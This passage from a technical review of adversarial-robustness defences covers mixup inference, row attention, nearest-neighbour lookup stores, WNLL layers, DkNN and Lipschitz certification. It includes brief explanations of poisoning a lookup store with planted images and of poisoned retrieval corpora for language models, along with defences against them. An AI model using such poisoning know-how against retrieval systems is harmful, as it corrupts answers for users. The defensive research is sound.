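Pang and colleagues first classify the unblended image. One version of their method then draws xₛ from the classes other than the predicted one. If the network behaved perfectly linearly on ten classes, a clean image's class would score 0.5 at α = 0.5, and each of the other nine about 0.06. The right class would score highest as long as α was above 1/10. If an attack has caused a wrong prediction, xₛ never adds to the wrong class's score and sometimes adds to the right one's.

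Drawing xₛ from the predicted class would leave clean predictions unchanged, but under attack it would add 0.5 to the wrong class's score. Pang and colleagues found this choice more useful for detection, because blending changes the predicted label's score differently for clean and attacked images. Their combined version runs this detection test first and blends the image with examples from other classes only if it looks adversarial.

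The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are percentages on 1,000 test images. The attacker does not know about the blending and can perturb each image by up to 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Interpolated adversarial training is mixup with adversarial examples added.

| Training | Processing of the test image | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | None | 93.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Mixup | Blending with other classes | 83.9 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
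| Mixup | Detection, then blending | 82.9 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Mixup | Random cropping and resizing | 83.3 | 31.2 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary | Blending with other classes | 81.6 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Interpolated adversarial | None | 89.7 | 46.7 | 42.5 |
| Interpolated adversarial | Random cropping and resizing | 83.9 | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| Interpolated adversarial | Blending with other classes | 84.2 | 64.5 | 63.3 |

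Blending hardly helps a network with ordinary training, so the linear behaviour learned from mixup is essential. But random cropping, which uses no other images, gives most of the benefit. It is ten points better than plain blending on the mixup network after 200 steps, and three points worse on the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network reaches 42.5% with blending and 41.3% with a similar random-resizing method.

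Pang and colleagues also attacked the full method by averaging gradients over many random blends. They report that blending still improved robustness, though later work with stronger attacks disputes this.

### Rows that borrow from other rows

In tabular data, each row is an example and each column is a feature. Some networks for tabular data let rows exchange information through attention. The network computes query, key and value vectors for each row. It compares a row's query with the keys of all rows, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the row's own representation. The weights cover all rows rather than only K neighbours, but training can concentrate them on a few.

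In *SAINT*, Somepalli, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) alternate this step with ordinary attention among the columns of a row. Before the rows interact, they join the embeddings of all the columns into one long vector per row, so one row's age can affect another row's income. The rows come from the same batch, usually of 256. If a value is missing or noisy, they say, the row can "borrow the corresponding features from other similar data samples".

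They tested this by corrupting the training data. When they replaced 10% to 90% of the features with values from other random rows, performance fell only slightly until 70%, and the versions with attention between rows held up better than the version without it. When they removed values instead, the version that relied only on attention between rows did worse than the other two, which still performed well with 90% of the values missing. This result goes against the claim about borrowing missing values. Both tests also measure how well the network learns from bad data, not whether clean rows can repair a damaged row at prediction time.

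On complete data, attention between rows slightly raises the average area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), from 92.6% to 93.1% across 14 two-class data sets. The gain is larger on tables with few rows and many columns. On one with 200 rows and 783 features, the area rises from 86.9% to 92.8% when the model uses attention between rows but not between columns.

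SAINT also probably does not draw mainly on similar rows. In a batch of 20 handwritten digits, almost all the attention went to a few images, whichever digit the network was processing. Somepalli and colleagues suggest that these are difficult cases that the network uses for comparison.

The published SAINT code lets a test row attend to other test rows. *TabR* (2023) points out that many applications need to process inputs independently, and that attending to test rows can lower accuracy because the network learned from training rows. Its experiments use a modified SAINT that attends only to training rows. *MultiTab* (2025) adds that attention between rows requires a lot of computation for large batches and can make training unstable when the signal in the data is weak.

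In *Self-Attention Between Datapoints*, Kossen, Band and colleagues (2021) give their Non-Parametric Transformer the labeled training rows together with the test rows whose labels it has to predict. To test directly whether the network looks up labels in other rows, they gave it each row twice, once with the label hidden and once with it visible. Its predictions had a 99.9% correlation with the visible labels. When they changed a visible label to an implausible value, the prediction changed to match.

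On ordinary data, they measured how much each prediction depends on the other rows by shuffling every column of those rows while leaving the row being predicted intact. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on MNIST and not at all on a breast cancer data set. On four regression tasks, the error rose by 7% to 52%. For images, then, the network relies almost entirely on the input itself, so the other rows would do little to correct a perturbation of that input. PeerNets and RaCNN prevent this reliance by discarding the input's own features.

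Rows similar to the test row affected its prediction more than other rows did. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the network may be averaging out the rows' noise, but they did not check this by adding noise to test rows.

### What the store has to provide

A lookup can only return stored images, so with K = 50, a class with 20 stored images fills at most 20 of the 50 places, and images of other things fill the rest. If a class makes up one in ten million posted photographs, a store of randomly chosen photographs needs about 500 million images to contain 50 of that class. Choosing images by hashtag is more efficient, and Dubey and colleagues gained 1 to 4 points from it with stores of equal size.

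The store needs images that lie close to the test image, as well as enough images of each class. Finding close matches takes many more images when a class varies a lot. The ImageNet training set has about 1,280 images per class, but using it as the store gives only 47.1% accuracy on clean images. Dubey and colleagues found that each doubling of the store added about the same number of percentage points, so each further point requires more images than the last.

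Searching a large store takes a lot of memory and computation. At four bytes per number, the 256 features of a billion images fill about a terabyte, and comparing a test image with each takes 256 billion multiplications. For the store of fifty billion, Dubey and colleagues had to compress the features further, so its lower accuracy does not prove that random images are worse. Approximate search cuts the time to milliseconds. Attention between all rows scales much worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rows. Kossen and colleagues filled 24 GB of GPU memory with about 8,000 rows and had to split larger data sets into random subsets. Mixup inference needs no search, but it runs the network 30 times per image.

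The defender must also be able to trust the store. If the store holds labels, as the Non-Parametric Transformer's does, anyone who can alter a label can alter predictions. In the web-scale defence, the labels come from the network, so an attacker has to plant images that lie near the target and that the network misclassifies. Anyone who can post images to the store's source could try this.

The number of images an attacker must plant depends on the weighting rule. Suppose the network splits each genuine neighbour evenly between the right class and one other, and assigns each planted image entirely to a third class. With equal weights, the attacker must plant 17 of the 50 neighbours for the third class to score highest. The diversity rule suppresses irrelevant neighbours, but it also gives more weight to planted images that the network classifies with high confidence. Each planted image then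 has a weight of 20 and each genuine one 2.4, so three planted images are enough.

Poisoned document stores have become a practical concern for language models that answer questions using retrieved text. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, groups the defences by when they act: during retrieval, while reordering the results, while generating the answer, or afterwards, when tracing the source of an error. One defence trains the retriever to rank plausible but misleading passages lower. *RAGuard* (2026) combines this training with a second check after retrieval. In its test, a language model rewrote the correct passage for 30% of the questions into a misleading one. The paper warns that passages optimised against the retriever could be more damaging.

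### Protecting the search

Even with a clean store, the perturbed input still determines which neighbours are retrieved. One remedy is a feature extractor that perturbations hardly affect. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests this with 15,000 stored photographs. The attack changes each colour value of a query image by up to 4/255 to move its feature vector as far as possible. Of three extractors compared in sample pictures, only a version of CLIP trained for adversarial robustness still retrieved images with the right content. The comparison does not feed the neighbours to a classifier, but it suggests that a lookup defence may need a network that already resists perturbations, at least for the search.

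*Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) uses a more laborious method, fine-tuning a network for each query so that a hidden trigger responds only to that query. When noise was added to the query, this method found the original among the stored images more consistently than searches by distance or cosine similarity. The method is meant to explain predictions by showing similar examples, and the noise was not adversarial.

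*Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) retrieves related texts to help a classifier recognise malicious messages. A single misleading result can cause a wrong prediction. For example, a harmless remark about disliking the colour black may retrieve a racist sentence with almost the same wording. The method therefore trains the classifier to give the same answer even when the message or the retrieved texts are misleading, so its later layers learn to tolerate failed searches. RaCNN and the web-scale defence have no such protection when most of the neighbours are wrong.

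## Spreading labels instead of smoothing features

A lookup can also leave the test input's representation unchanged and use the neighbours only to choose a label. If most of the neighbouring training examples are labelled "cat", the method can predict "cat".

### A final layer that interpolates labels

An image classifier normally ends in a linear classifier and a softmax, with the same weights for every input. *Deep Neural Nets with Interpolating Function as Output Activation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) replaces both with a layer called the weighted nonlocal Laplacian (WNLL), which computes each test input's label from stored examples.

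Let u(x) be the score of point x for one class. The layer fixes u at 1 for stored examples of that class and at 0 for all other stored examples. It then chooses the scores of the test inputs to minimise

E(u) = ½ Σ w(x, y)(u(x) − u(y))²,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of points, and w(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ²) compares their latent representations. This is the Laplacian smoothness measure again, with labels as the signal. At the minimum, each test input's score is the weighted average of the scores of its neighbours, which can include other test inputs.

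That causes trouble when labels are scarce. If only one in a hundred of an input's neighbours has a label, that label makes up about 1% of the average, and the unlabelled points mostly average one another. The WNLL therefore gives labelled points extra weight. When the weights are symmetric, the equation for each test input x is

Σ w(x, y)(u(x) − u(y)) + c Σ w(x, y)(u(x) − g(y)) = 0.

The first sum runs over the unlabelled points and the second over the labelled ones, whose fixed scores are g(y). The factor c is (R + 1)/2, where R is the total number of points divided by the number of labelled ones. With one label per hundred points, c is 50.5, and the single labelled neighbour now supplies about a third of the average. *Graph Interpolating Activation Improves Both Natural and Robust Accuracies* (Wang and Osher, 2019) cites a proof that, when the weight grows like R, the scores converge to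 a smooth function on the surface where the data lie.

At test time, the layer solves this linear system once for each class, with one equation per test input. To keep the system small, Wang and Osher use only the 30 nearest neighbours of each point. They set σ to the distance to the 15th nearest neighbour.

### Two labelled points and one test input

Suppose P is a stored example of class A at 0 on a line, Q is one of class B at 2, and σ = 1. A test input at 0.9 has weights of exp(−0.81) = 0.445 to P and exp(−1.21) = 0.298 to Q. Its score for class A is

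u = 0.445c / (0.445c + 0.298c) = 0.60.

The extra weight c cancels because all the input's neighbours have labels. For a test input x anywhere in the space, the same calculation gives

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−(‖x − Q‖² − ‖x − P‖²)/σ²)).

The ‖x‖² terms also cancel, so the exponent is linear in x. With two stored examples, the layer is therefore an ordinary logistic classifier with its boundary halfway between them. An input at 0.5 scores 0.88, and a perturbation that moves it to 1.2 lowers the score to 0.31 and changes the label. Any extra robustness has to come from many stored examples, which can form a curved boundary, or from features that training has adapted to the layer.

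A second test input, at 1.2, changes the result for the first.

| Test inputs in the batch | c | Class A score at 0.9 | Class A score at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | Any | 0.599 | 0.310 |
| Both, no extra weight | 1 | 0.495 | 0.411 |
| Both, with extra weight | 1.5 | 0.508 | 0.398 |

The two inputs are close together, so their scores become more similar. Without the extra weight, the first input switches to class B. As with the few-shot filter, an image's prediction can therefore depend on which other images are in the same batch. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Defense via the Data-Dependent Activation, Total Variation Minimization, and Adversarial Training* that the batch size had minimal influence on attack and defence. They used 500 test images with 500 stored ones, for which c is 1.5.

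The stored examples must cover every class. Covering N equally common classes by random sampling takes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) draws on average, or about 29 for ten classes, 519 for a hundred and 7,485 for a thousand. The layer's designers name memory as an obstacle to using it on ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-10, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that the layer raised a ResNet-20's test time from 0.66 to 14.1 seconds and nearly doubled its training time.

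### Training through a substitute layer

Training requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, but the WNLL gives its output only as the solution of a linear system. Wang, Luo and colleagues considered this gradient too difficult to compute, so they used a substitute. They added a small block (one fully connected layer and a ReLU) after the network, followed by two branches, a linear classifier and the WNLL.

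Training alternates between the two branches. First, the whole network trains for 400 epochs with the linear classifier. Then half the training set serves as stored examples, and the WNLL predicts labels for the rest. The WNLL's predictions determine the value of the loss, but the gradient passes back through the linear classifier. This second stage lasts five epochs and updates only the added block. Both stages then repeat. The network does not use the linear classifier at test time.

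The justification for the approximation is heuristic. The WNLL defines a harmonic function, one whose value at each point is an average of the values around it, and a linear function is the simplest nonconstant harmonic function. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that the approximation worked well in training but called it far from optimal.

### Accuracy on clean images

PeerNets lose accuracy on clean images, whereas the WNLL gains it. The table gives test errors in percent, as medians of five runs.

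| Network and training data | Softmax | WNLL |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 7.99 | 5.95 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 7.24 | 5.61 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.41 | 4.98 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 28.86 | 23.74 |
| ResNet-110, first 1,000 images of CIFAR-10 | 42.94 | 28.29 |

The gain is largest with little training data. Some of it comes from the lookup itself, because accuracy jumped in the experiments with reduced training sets as soon as Wang and colleagues switched from the linear classifier to the WNLL for predictions. The layer also has the advantage of using the other test images in its batch, which the softmax networks don't do.

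Good features matter more than the interpolation. Applied to raw pixels, the WNLL reached 97.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 92.7% for a softmax classifier, but on CIFAR-10 it reached only 40.7%, compared with 39.9% for softmax.

### Accuracy under attack

The designers conjectured that the layer would also make networks more stable under adversarial attack. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this on ResNet-56, without adversarial training, using FGSM, its iterated form IFGSM, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that produces a wrong label. The last two attacks ran for ten steps each. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.02 is about 5/255.

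| Attack | Softmax | WNLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 36.9 | 58.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 20.5 | 29.2 |
| IFGSM, ε = 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |
| IFGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.9 | 18.3 |

The layer helps against a single step, but ten steps defeat it almost completely. The conjecture therefore fails for networks with ordinary training.

The defence paper's abstract claims an improvement of 38.9 percentage points for ResNet-56 under the strongest IFGSM attack. This result comes from using the WNLL together with total variation minimisation, which removes fine detail from the attacked image before classification, and extra training on images simplified the same way. Together, they raise accuracy from 0.25% to 39.1%. The softmax network with the same two additions reaches 37.9%, so the WNLL accounts for 1.2 points. The attack also did not account for the image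 processing.

The results differ with adversarial training. Wang and Osher trained both kinds of network on PGD examples and attacked them with a budget of 8/255 for FGSM and IFGSM. Accuracies on CIFAR-10 are again in percent.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | IFGSM, 20 steps | IFGSM, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, softmax | 75.11 | 50.89 | 46.03 | 46.01 | 58.73 |
| ResNet-20, WNLL | 75.53 | 55.76 | 53.31 | 53.26 | 63.82 |
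| ResNet-56, softmax | 79.32 | 55.05 | 50.98 | 50.06 | 61.75 |
| ResNet-56, WNLL | 79.52 | 60.50 | 58.19 | 57.26 | 67.93 |
| WideResNet-34, softmax | 84.05 | 51.93 | 48.93 | 48.32 | 59.04 |
| WideResNet-34, WNLL | 84.95 | 65.50 | 63.03 | 62.25 | 72.37 |

Under 20 steps of IFGSM, the WNLL raises accuracy by about 7 points on the two smaller networks and 14 on the largest. The 14-point gain is over a weak baseline, since the softmax version of the largest network does worse than ResNet-56 under every attack. Compared with TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, the gain is about 6 points. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3, the WNLL raises accuracy under 100 steps of IFGSM from 96.1% to 96.9%.

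The size of the gain is also uncertain. According to the April 2020 revision of the defence paper, the WNLL raises the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-20 under IFGSM from about 46% to about 69%. That is a gain of 23 points, while Wang and Osher had measured 7. The training attacks used different step sizes, 8/255 in one and 2/255 in the other, but the later text does not explain the gap.

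All the white-box attacks in these experiments use the substitute gradient from the linear classifier. If that gradient points in a poor direction, the attacks will understate how vulnerable the network is. One check is to attack the softmax network and test the WNLL network on the resulting images. An attacker with full access to the WNLL network should lower its accuracy more than these transferred images do. For ResNet-56, however, the transferred images lowered accuracy slightly more, to 60.0% under FGSM and 57.9% under 20 steps of IFGSM, compared with 60.5% and 58.2% for the direct attacks. The direct attacks were therefore probably not the best available. These two results also do not fit Wang and Osher's statement that transferred attacks are less effective.

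Two attacked images provide some evidence that the lookup works as intended, but they are too few to show how often it does. For an MNIST digit, all five nearest stored examples had the right class, and for a CIFAR-10 image, the three nearest of the five did. Increasing the number of neighbours from 30 to 60 lowered ResNet-56's accuracy under 20 steps of IFGSM from 58.2% to 55.8%, perhaps because the additional neighbours were too far away.

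### Labels that can change

The WNLL never alters a stored example's label. Label propagation, an established method for learning from partly labelled data, does not hold the labels fixed. Lassance and colleagues give its formula as

Z = (I − αA)⁻¹Y,

where A is the normalised adjacency matrix of a neighbour graph. Each labelled image's row in Y has a 1 in the column of its class, and the rows of unlabelled images are zero. For α below 1, the inverse equals I + αA + α²A² + …, so labels travel along paths of every length and lose strength with each step. Since A = I − L for the normalised Laplacian L, this is also the low-pass filter 1/(1 + γλ) with γ = α/(1 − α), up to a constant factor. The same filter can smooth features or labels, depending on which matrix one multiplies by it.

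Suppose an image labelled "cat" has two neighbours, both labelled "dog", and the graph has no other edges. With α = 0.9, the image scores 5.3 for cat and 6.7 for dog, so label spreading changes its label to "dog". This can correct a labelling mistake, but it can also mislabel an unusual cat.

Lassance and colleagues describe how the method can be used in training. A network first learns from the labelled images. Label propagation then assigns provisional labels to the rest, and the network trains further on both sets, with less weight on uncertain labels. This reduced the error on CIFAR-10 and miniImageNet, but the reduction was smaller when more images were labelled at the start. The result is an ordinary network that needs no stored examples at test time.

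### Collecting votes at every layer

The WNLL searches for neighbours only at the end of the network, where the effect of an attack may have grown through every layer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search at every layer. They reason that a misclassified image starts out as an image of the right class, so some layer must have moved its representation towards the wrong class. The labels of its neighbours should therefore change partway through the network.

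DkNN works with a network that has already had ordinary training. At each layer, it finds the k training examples whose representations are most similar to that of the test input x, by cosine similarity, and collects their labels. The nonconformity α(x, j) of a candidate label j is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j.

The method judges whether a count is high by comparing it with the counts for a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. The score pⱼ(x) is the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity for their true label is at least α(x, j). The method predicts the label with the highest score. That score is the prediction's credibility, and one minus the second-highest score is its confidence.

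Take three layers with five neighbours each, and ten calibration examples with counts of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9.

| Input | Panda neighbours, by layer | Bus neighbours, by layer | p for panda | p for bus | Prediction | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean panda | 5, 5, 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Panda | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Attacked panda | 5, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Bus | 0.2 | 0.9 |

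At the last layer, the attacked image's neighbors are all buses, so a vote there would be unanimous. Its neighbors at the first layer include pandas, which lowers the credibility to 0.2. Confidence stays at 0.9 because it depends only on how poorly the second-best label fits.

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 or 850 calibration examples. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, going from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on a set of traffic signs. For images unlike the training data, such as those that were geometrically transformed or came from unfamiliar classes, mean credibility was below 10%, whereas the softmax gave 20% to 50%.

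They also report that adversarial images from existing attacks have low credibility, and that an attacker who targets DkNN often has to change what the picture shows. They argue that early layers respond to simple features, which a small perturbation cannot easily push towards another class. But early representations separate the classes less well, so even a clean image may have many neighbours of the wrong class there. Calibration allows for this by treating higher counts of such neighbours as normal, which makes a conflict between layers harder to detect.

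### Averaging features and averaging scores

Smoothing features and averaging class scores can be the same operation. If the layers after the lookup are a linear classifier g(z) = Vz + b, and the weights wₖ sum to 1, then

g(Σ wₖxₖ) = V(Σ wₖxₖ) + b = Σ wₖ(Vxₖ + b) = Σ wₖg(xₖ).

With a nonlinear g this generally fails. Two ReLU units can compute g(z) = |z|, and for neighbours at −1 and 1 with equal weights,

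g(½·(−1) + ½·1) = 0, but ½g(−1) + ½g(1) = 1.

Both stored examples score 1, while their average scores 0. Averaging the scores always stays within the range of the neighbours' scores.

The example of six points in a plane is a linear case, because its second rule assigns class A when the first coordinate exceeds the second. For the three neighbours of the input at (0.3, 0.6), the first coordinate minus the second is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The mean of these differences is 1.0, which is also the difference at the neighbours' average, (1, 0). PeerNets' second lookup comes just before the classifier. If only average pooling and a linear classifier follow it, this lookup is equivalent to averaging the class scores of stored pixels. The first lookup is followed by several nonlinear blocks, so it does not reduce to a vote.

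The equality holds for scores before the softmax, but not for the probabilities after it. Suppose class A's score is 10 higher than class B's for one neighbour and 2 lower for each of two others. Class A's average lead is 2, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.88. Averaging the three probabilities instead gives class A only 0.41, so class B wins, as it would in a vote by label. One extreme neighbour can therefore decide the outcome when features or scores are averaged, while a vote limits its influence to its weight. True labels may also differ from the network's scores for the same stored examples, so a vote can use information missing from those scores.

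### Declining to answer

A vote also shows how far the neighbours disagree. In the six-point example, a defender who requires a unanimous vote would classify the input at (0.3, 0.6) but abstain on the one at (−0.1, 0.6), whose neighbours are split. Feature averaging assigns that input to class B without any warning, because a smoothed vector does not record which classes went into it. To abstain, a feature-smoothing method would need a separate test, such as a count of the neighbours' labels.

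DkNN users can predict roughly how many clean inputs a credibility threshold will reject. If clean test inputs resemble the calibration set, the true label's score falls below 0.1 for about 10% of them. Credibility is never lower than that score, so rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 should reject at most about 10% of clean inputs. The calibration set contains no attacked images, so it can't be used to estimate how many attacks the threshold would catch. An attacker who moves an input among examples of one wrong class at every layer would also get a unanimous vote for that class.

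Voting needs a label, or at least the network's prediction, for each stored example, while smoothing features needs neither. Smoothing also suits tasks whose output is not a class, such as redrawing a photograph or finding where it was taken.

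## How denoising one input differs from making the whole network function smooth

Averaging features and counting votes both use stored examples to correct a test input at prediction time. Other defences change how the network is trained and add no correction at prediction time. Rosar Kos Lassance draws this contrast in his thesis when he compares his own training method with PeerNets. He calls PeerNets a "denoising of the inference (test) image" and says his own method produces a smooth network function. But he also writes that PeerNets work by "combining inputs in order to generate a smooth network function", which gives both methods the same goal. A lookup produces a function that is flat near the stored examples, but that function does not generally have a small Lipschitz constant, which most robustness guarantees rely on.

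### Robustness near the training examples

In the thesis, a network function f is α-robust over a set of inputs R, within a radius r, if

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ α‖δ‖ for every x in R and every perturbation δ shorter than r.

α limits the ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input. If R contains every possible input and r is infinite, f has a Lipschitz constant of at most α. Rosar Kos Lassance wanted a weaker condition because a classifier has to change its answer somewhere. A sharp change is acceptable between two classes but not right next to an example, so he takes R to be the training set and keeps r small.

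He illustrates this with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where R consists of the points −10 and 10. For r = 5, the smallest α that works is about 0.001. It rises to about 0.07 once r is large enough for perturbations to cross the steep part of the curve around zero.

A nearest-neighbour classifier does even better, with α = 0 for any r up to half the smallest distance between training examples of different classes, because a perturbation shorter than that leaves an example closer to its original position than to any example of another class. A lookup therefore satisfies the definition at least as well as a smooth function does. The definition also gives no guarantee for test images, which are not in R. Rosar Kos Lassance estimated α for real networks by adding random noise to training images, which can miss the steeper directions that an attacker looks for.

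### What a Lipschitz constant certifies

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, separate a classifier's scores from its decision. The decision jumps from one label to another at a class boundary, so it cannot have a Lipschitz constant unless the classifier gives every input the same label. The scores can change gradually. Suppose they have a Lipschitz constant of at most L in the L2 norm, and the winning score leads the next one by m. Then no perturbation shorter than

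m / (√2 L)

changes the label. A perturbation δ changes the list of scores by a vector of length at most L‖δ‖. The lead shrinks fastest if this change lowers the winner and raises the runner-up equally, by L‖δ‖/√2 each, which takes √2 L‖δ‖ off the lead. In the L∞ norm, both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖, so the radius is m/(2L).

With scores of 2.0 and 1.3 and L = 1, the L2 radius is 0.49. If an attacker spreads that change evenly over a CIFAR image, each colour value moves by about 2.3/255. The certificate requires only one run of the network. It guarantees that the label does not change within this radius, but the label may still be wrong.

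A small L does not by itself guarantee a large radius. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training such networks, notes that dividing the scores by a constant divides L by the same constant, and uses this to control L during training. The lead m shrinks by the same factor, so the radius does not change.

One of Rosar Kos Lassance's objections to global Lipschitz limits is based on the constant a network needs to output exact label vectors, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, for all its training images. He calculated that, in the L∞ norm, a limit below about 4 would keep the training error from reaching zero on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet. This conflict arises because the training targets demand a fixed gap between scores. A classifier only needs the right score to be the highest, which weakens the objection. For two images of different classes at distance d, a single score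 can measure the signed distance to a boundary halfway between them. That score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, gives both images the right sign, and certifies a radius of d/2 for each, which is the most any classifier can achieve for both.

Computing the exact constant L is NP-hard, so researchers usually multiply the constants of the layers, which gives an upper bound. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and for a ReLU it is 1. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 58, even if no input difference is stretched by the full 1.5 at every layer. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a bound of 140.6 for an ordinary MNIST network with 96.5% accuracy, and 10.3 for a network trained to keep the bound low, with 97.8% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its method lowers the bound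 from 35.45 to 13.58, which would make every certified radius 2.6 times as large if the score leads stayed the same.

### Parseval networks

Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017 to keep each layer's constant near 1 during training. They penalise each weight matrix W by (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when W preserves lengths. In practice, training applies the update

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

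alongside the ordinary gradient steps. This turns each singular value s of W into (1 + β)s − βs³. Rosar Kos Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, used β = 0.01 when they reimplemented the method. One update then moves a singular value of 1.2 to 1.195 and one of 0.5 to 0.504, and leaves 1 unchanged. Where two branches of a residual network meet, they averaged the branches instead of adding them, because the sum of two functions with a constant of 1 can have a constant of 2.

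The update only pulls the weights towards the target, and the loss can pull them away again. Rosar Kos Lassance adds that Cisse and colleagues did not account for batch normalisation, which rescales the features and can undo the limit. He thinks this is why Parseval networks fit their training data so well. Parseval training therefore makes networks smoother than ordinary ones but does not provide a certificate.

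### Limiting how far layers separate the classes

Rosar Kos Lassance's own method adds a different penalty to the training loss. It builds a neighbour graph of the training batch at each ReLU and computes how smooth each class's label signal is on that graph. For class c at layer ℓ, this gives the total similarity T_ℓ(c) between the images of that class and all other images in the batch. The penalty for the layer is

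Σ |T_ℓ(c) − T_ℓ₋₁(c)|, summed over the classes,

and the loss includes its average over the layers. (The 2018 version takes the absolute value after summing, so a rise for one class can cancel a fall for another.)

The reasoning is that an ordinary network can move two similar images of different classes far apart, which also enlarges small perturbations there. A layer can also move the classes too close together, which leaves little room for error. The penalty discourages both. It ignores distances within a class and applies to an average over pairs, whereas a Lipschitz limit applies to every pair.

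Suppose a batch has two cats and two dogs, and each of the four cat–dog pairs has a similarity of 0.8. Then T is 3.2 for cats. Three layers later, each similarity is 0.2 and T is 0.8. The changes in T add up to 2.4 whether it falls by 0.8 at each layer or drops from 3.2 to 0.8 in one layer and then stays there. The penalty therefore depends on how far the classes separate in total, plus any reversals along the way, and does not favour gradual separation over sudden separation. Rosar Kos Lassance and colleagues nevertheless describe it as allowing distances to change only slowly. They acknowledge that it can keep the last layer from separating the classes completely.

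The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates in percent, from the thesis and from the review by Lassance and colleagues. Both attacks are about equally strong. The PGD budget is 0.01 in the L∞ norm, or about 2.5/255 if colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Ordinary network | With the Laplacian regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Natural corruptions, average | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| FGSM, one step | 66 | 49 |
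| PGD, 20 steps | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| Random values erased inside the network | 55 | 34 |
| Weights stored with 5 bits instead of 32 | 76 | 50 |

The regularizer helps considerably against a single-step attack. This gain does not seem to come from misleading gradients, because the regularized network's error was only 30% when the attack used gradients from the ordinary network. But a 20-step attack defeats it almost completely, and Lassance and colleagues describe the attacks it resists as weak. Added to adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 only from 32.8% to 33.7%. Its clearest benefit is against faults inside the network, since accuracy with randomly erased values rose from 35.2% to 55.6% in the same test.

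The regularizer reduces errors on naturally corrupted images less than the published measure implies. Lassance and colleagues report an improvement of 0.29 in the ratio of error on corrupted images to error on clean ones, which is 31.6/11.9 = 2.66 for the ordinary network and 31.3/13.2 = 2.37 for the regularized one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the regularized network's higher error on clean images. The effect also varied by corruption, with errors falling under Gaussian noise but rising under fog and contrast changes. Rosar Kos Lassance points out that fog and contrast changes move an image much further from the original, beyond the small radius in his definition.

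He also tested a network with a strict Lipschitz limit, which had error rates of 20.9% on clean images and 28.5% on corrupted ones, and an adversarially trained network, which had error rates of 12.8% and 18.8%. The training methods do not account for the whole difference, because the networks had different designs, and the adversarially trained one had more layers and also used ordinary data augmentation.

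### A loss that pushes classes apart

The same graph measure can also replace the usual classification loss. Bontonou, Lassance and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing Graph Smoothness Loss for Training Deep Learning Architectures*, build a neighbour graph from the network's outputs and minimise

Σ exp(−α‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖),

where the sum runs over the edges between images of different classes. With α = 2, which they used, a pair at distance 0.5 adds 0.37 to the loss and a pair at distance 1.5 adds 0.05. The loss does not pull images of the same class together, so a class can form several clusters. To keep the network from simply scattering all the outputs, Bontonou and colleagues scale each one to length 1.

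This loss is designed to minimize T at the output, while the Laplacian regularizer counteracts a fall in T. Both methods are nevertheless presented as improving robustness. A smooth label signal indicates that the classes are well separated, but the network function may still change quickly.

On CIFAR-10, the graph smoothness loss raised the error on clean images from 5.06% to 5.60%, but lowered the error on corrupted images by an average of 4.7% relative to the ordinary loss. This is a better result than the regularizer's, because it doesn't depend on a higher clean error. However, some of the gain may come from how Bontonou and colleagues classified the test images. They used a vote of each image's ten nearest training examples, but not for the ordinary network. They did not test adversarial perturbations.

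### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing averages at prediction time, like a lookup, but it uses noisy copies of the test input instead of stored examples. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Brau and colleagues explain that it works with any classifier and certifies a larger radius when the vote is more decisive. In the standard result, by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, the radius is

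σ Φ⁻¹(p)

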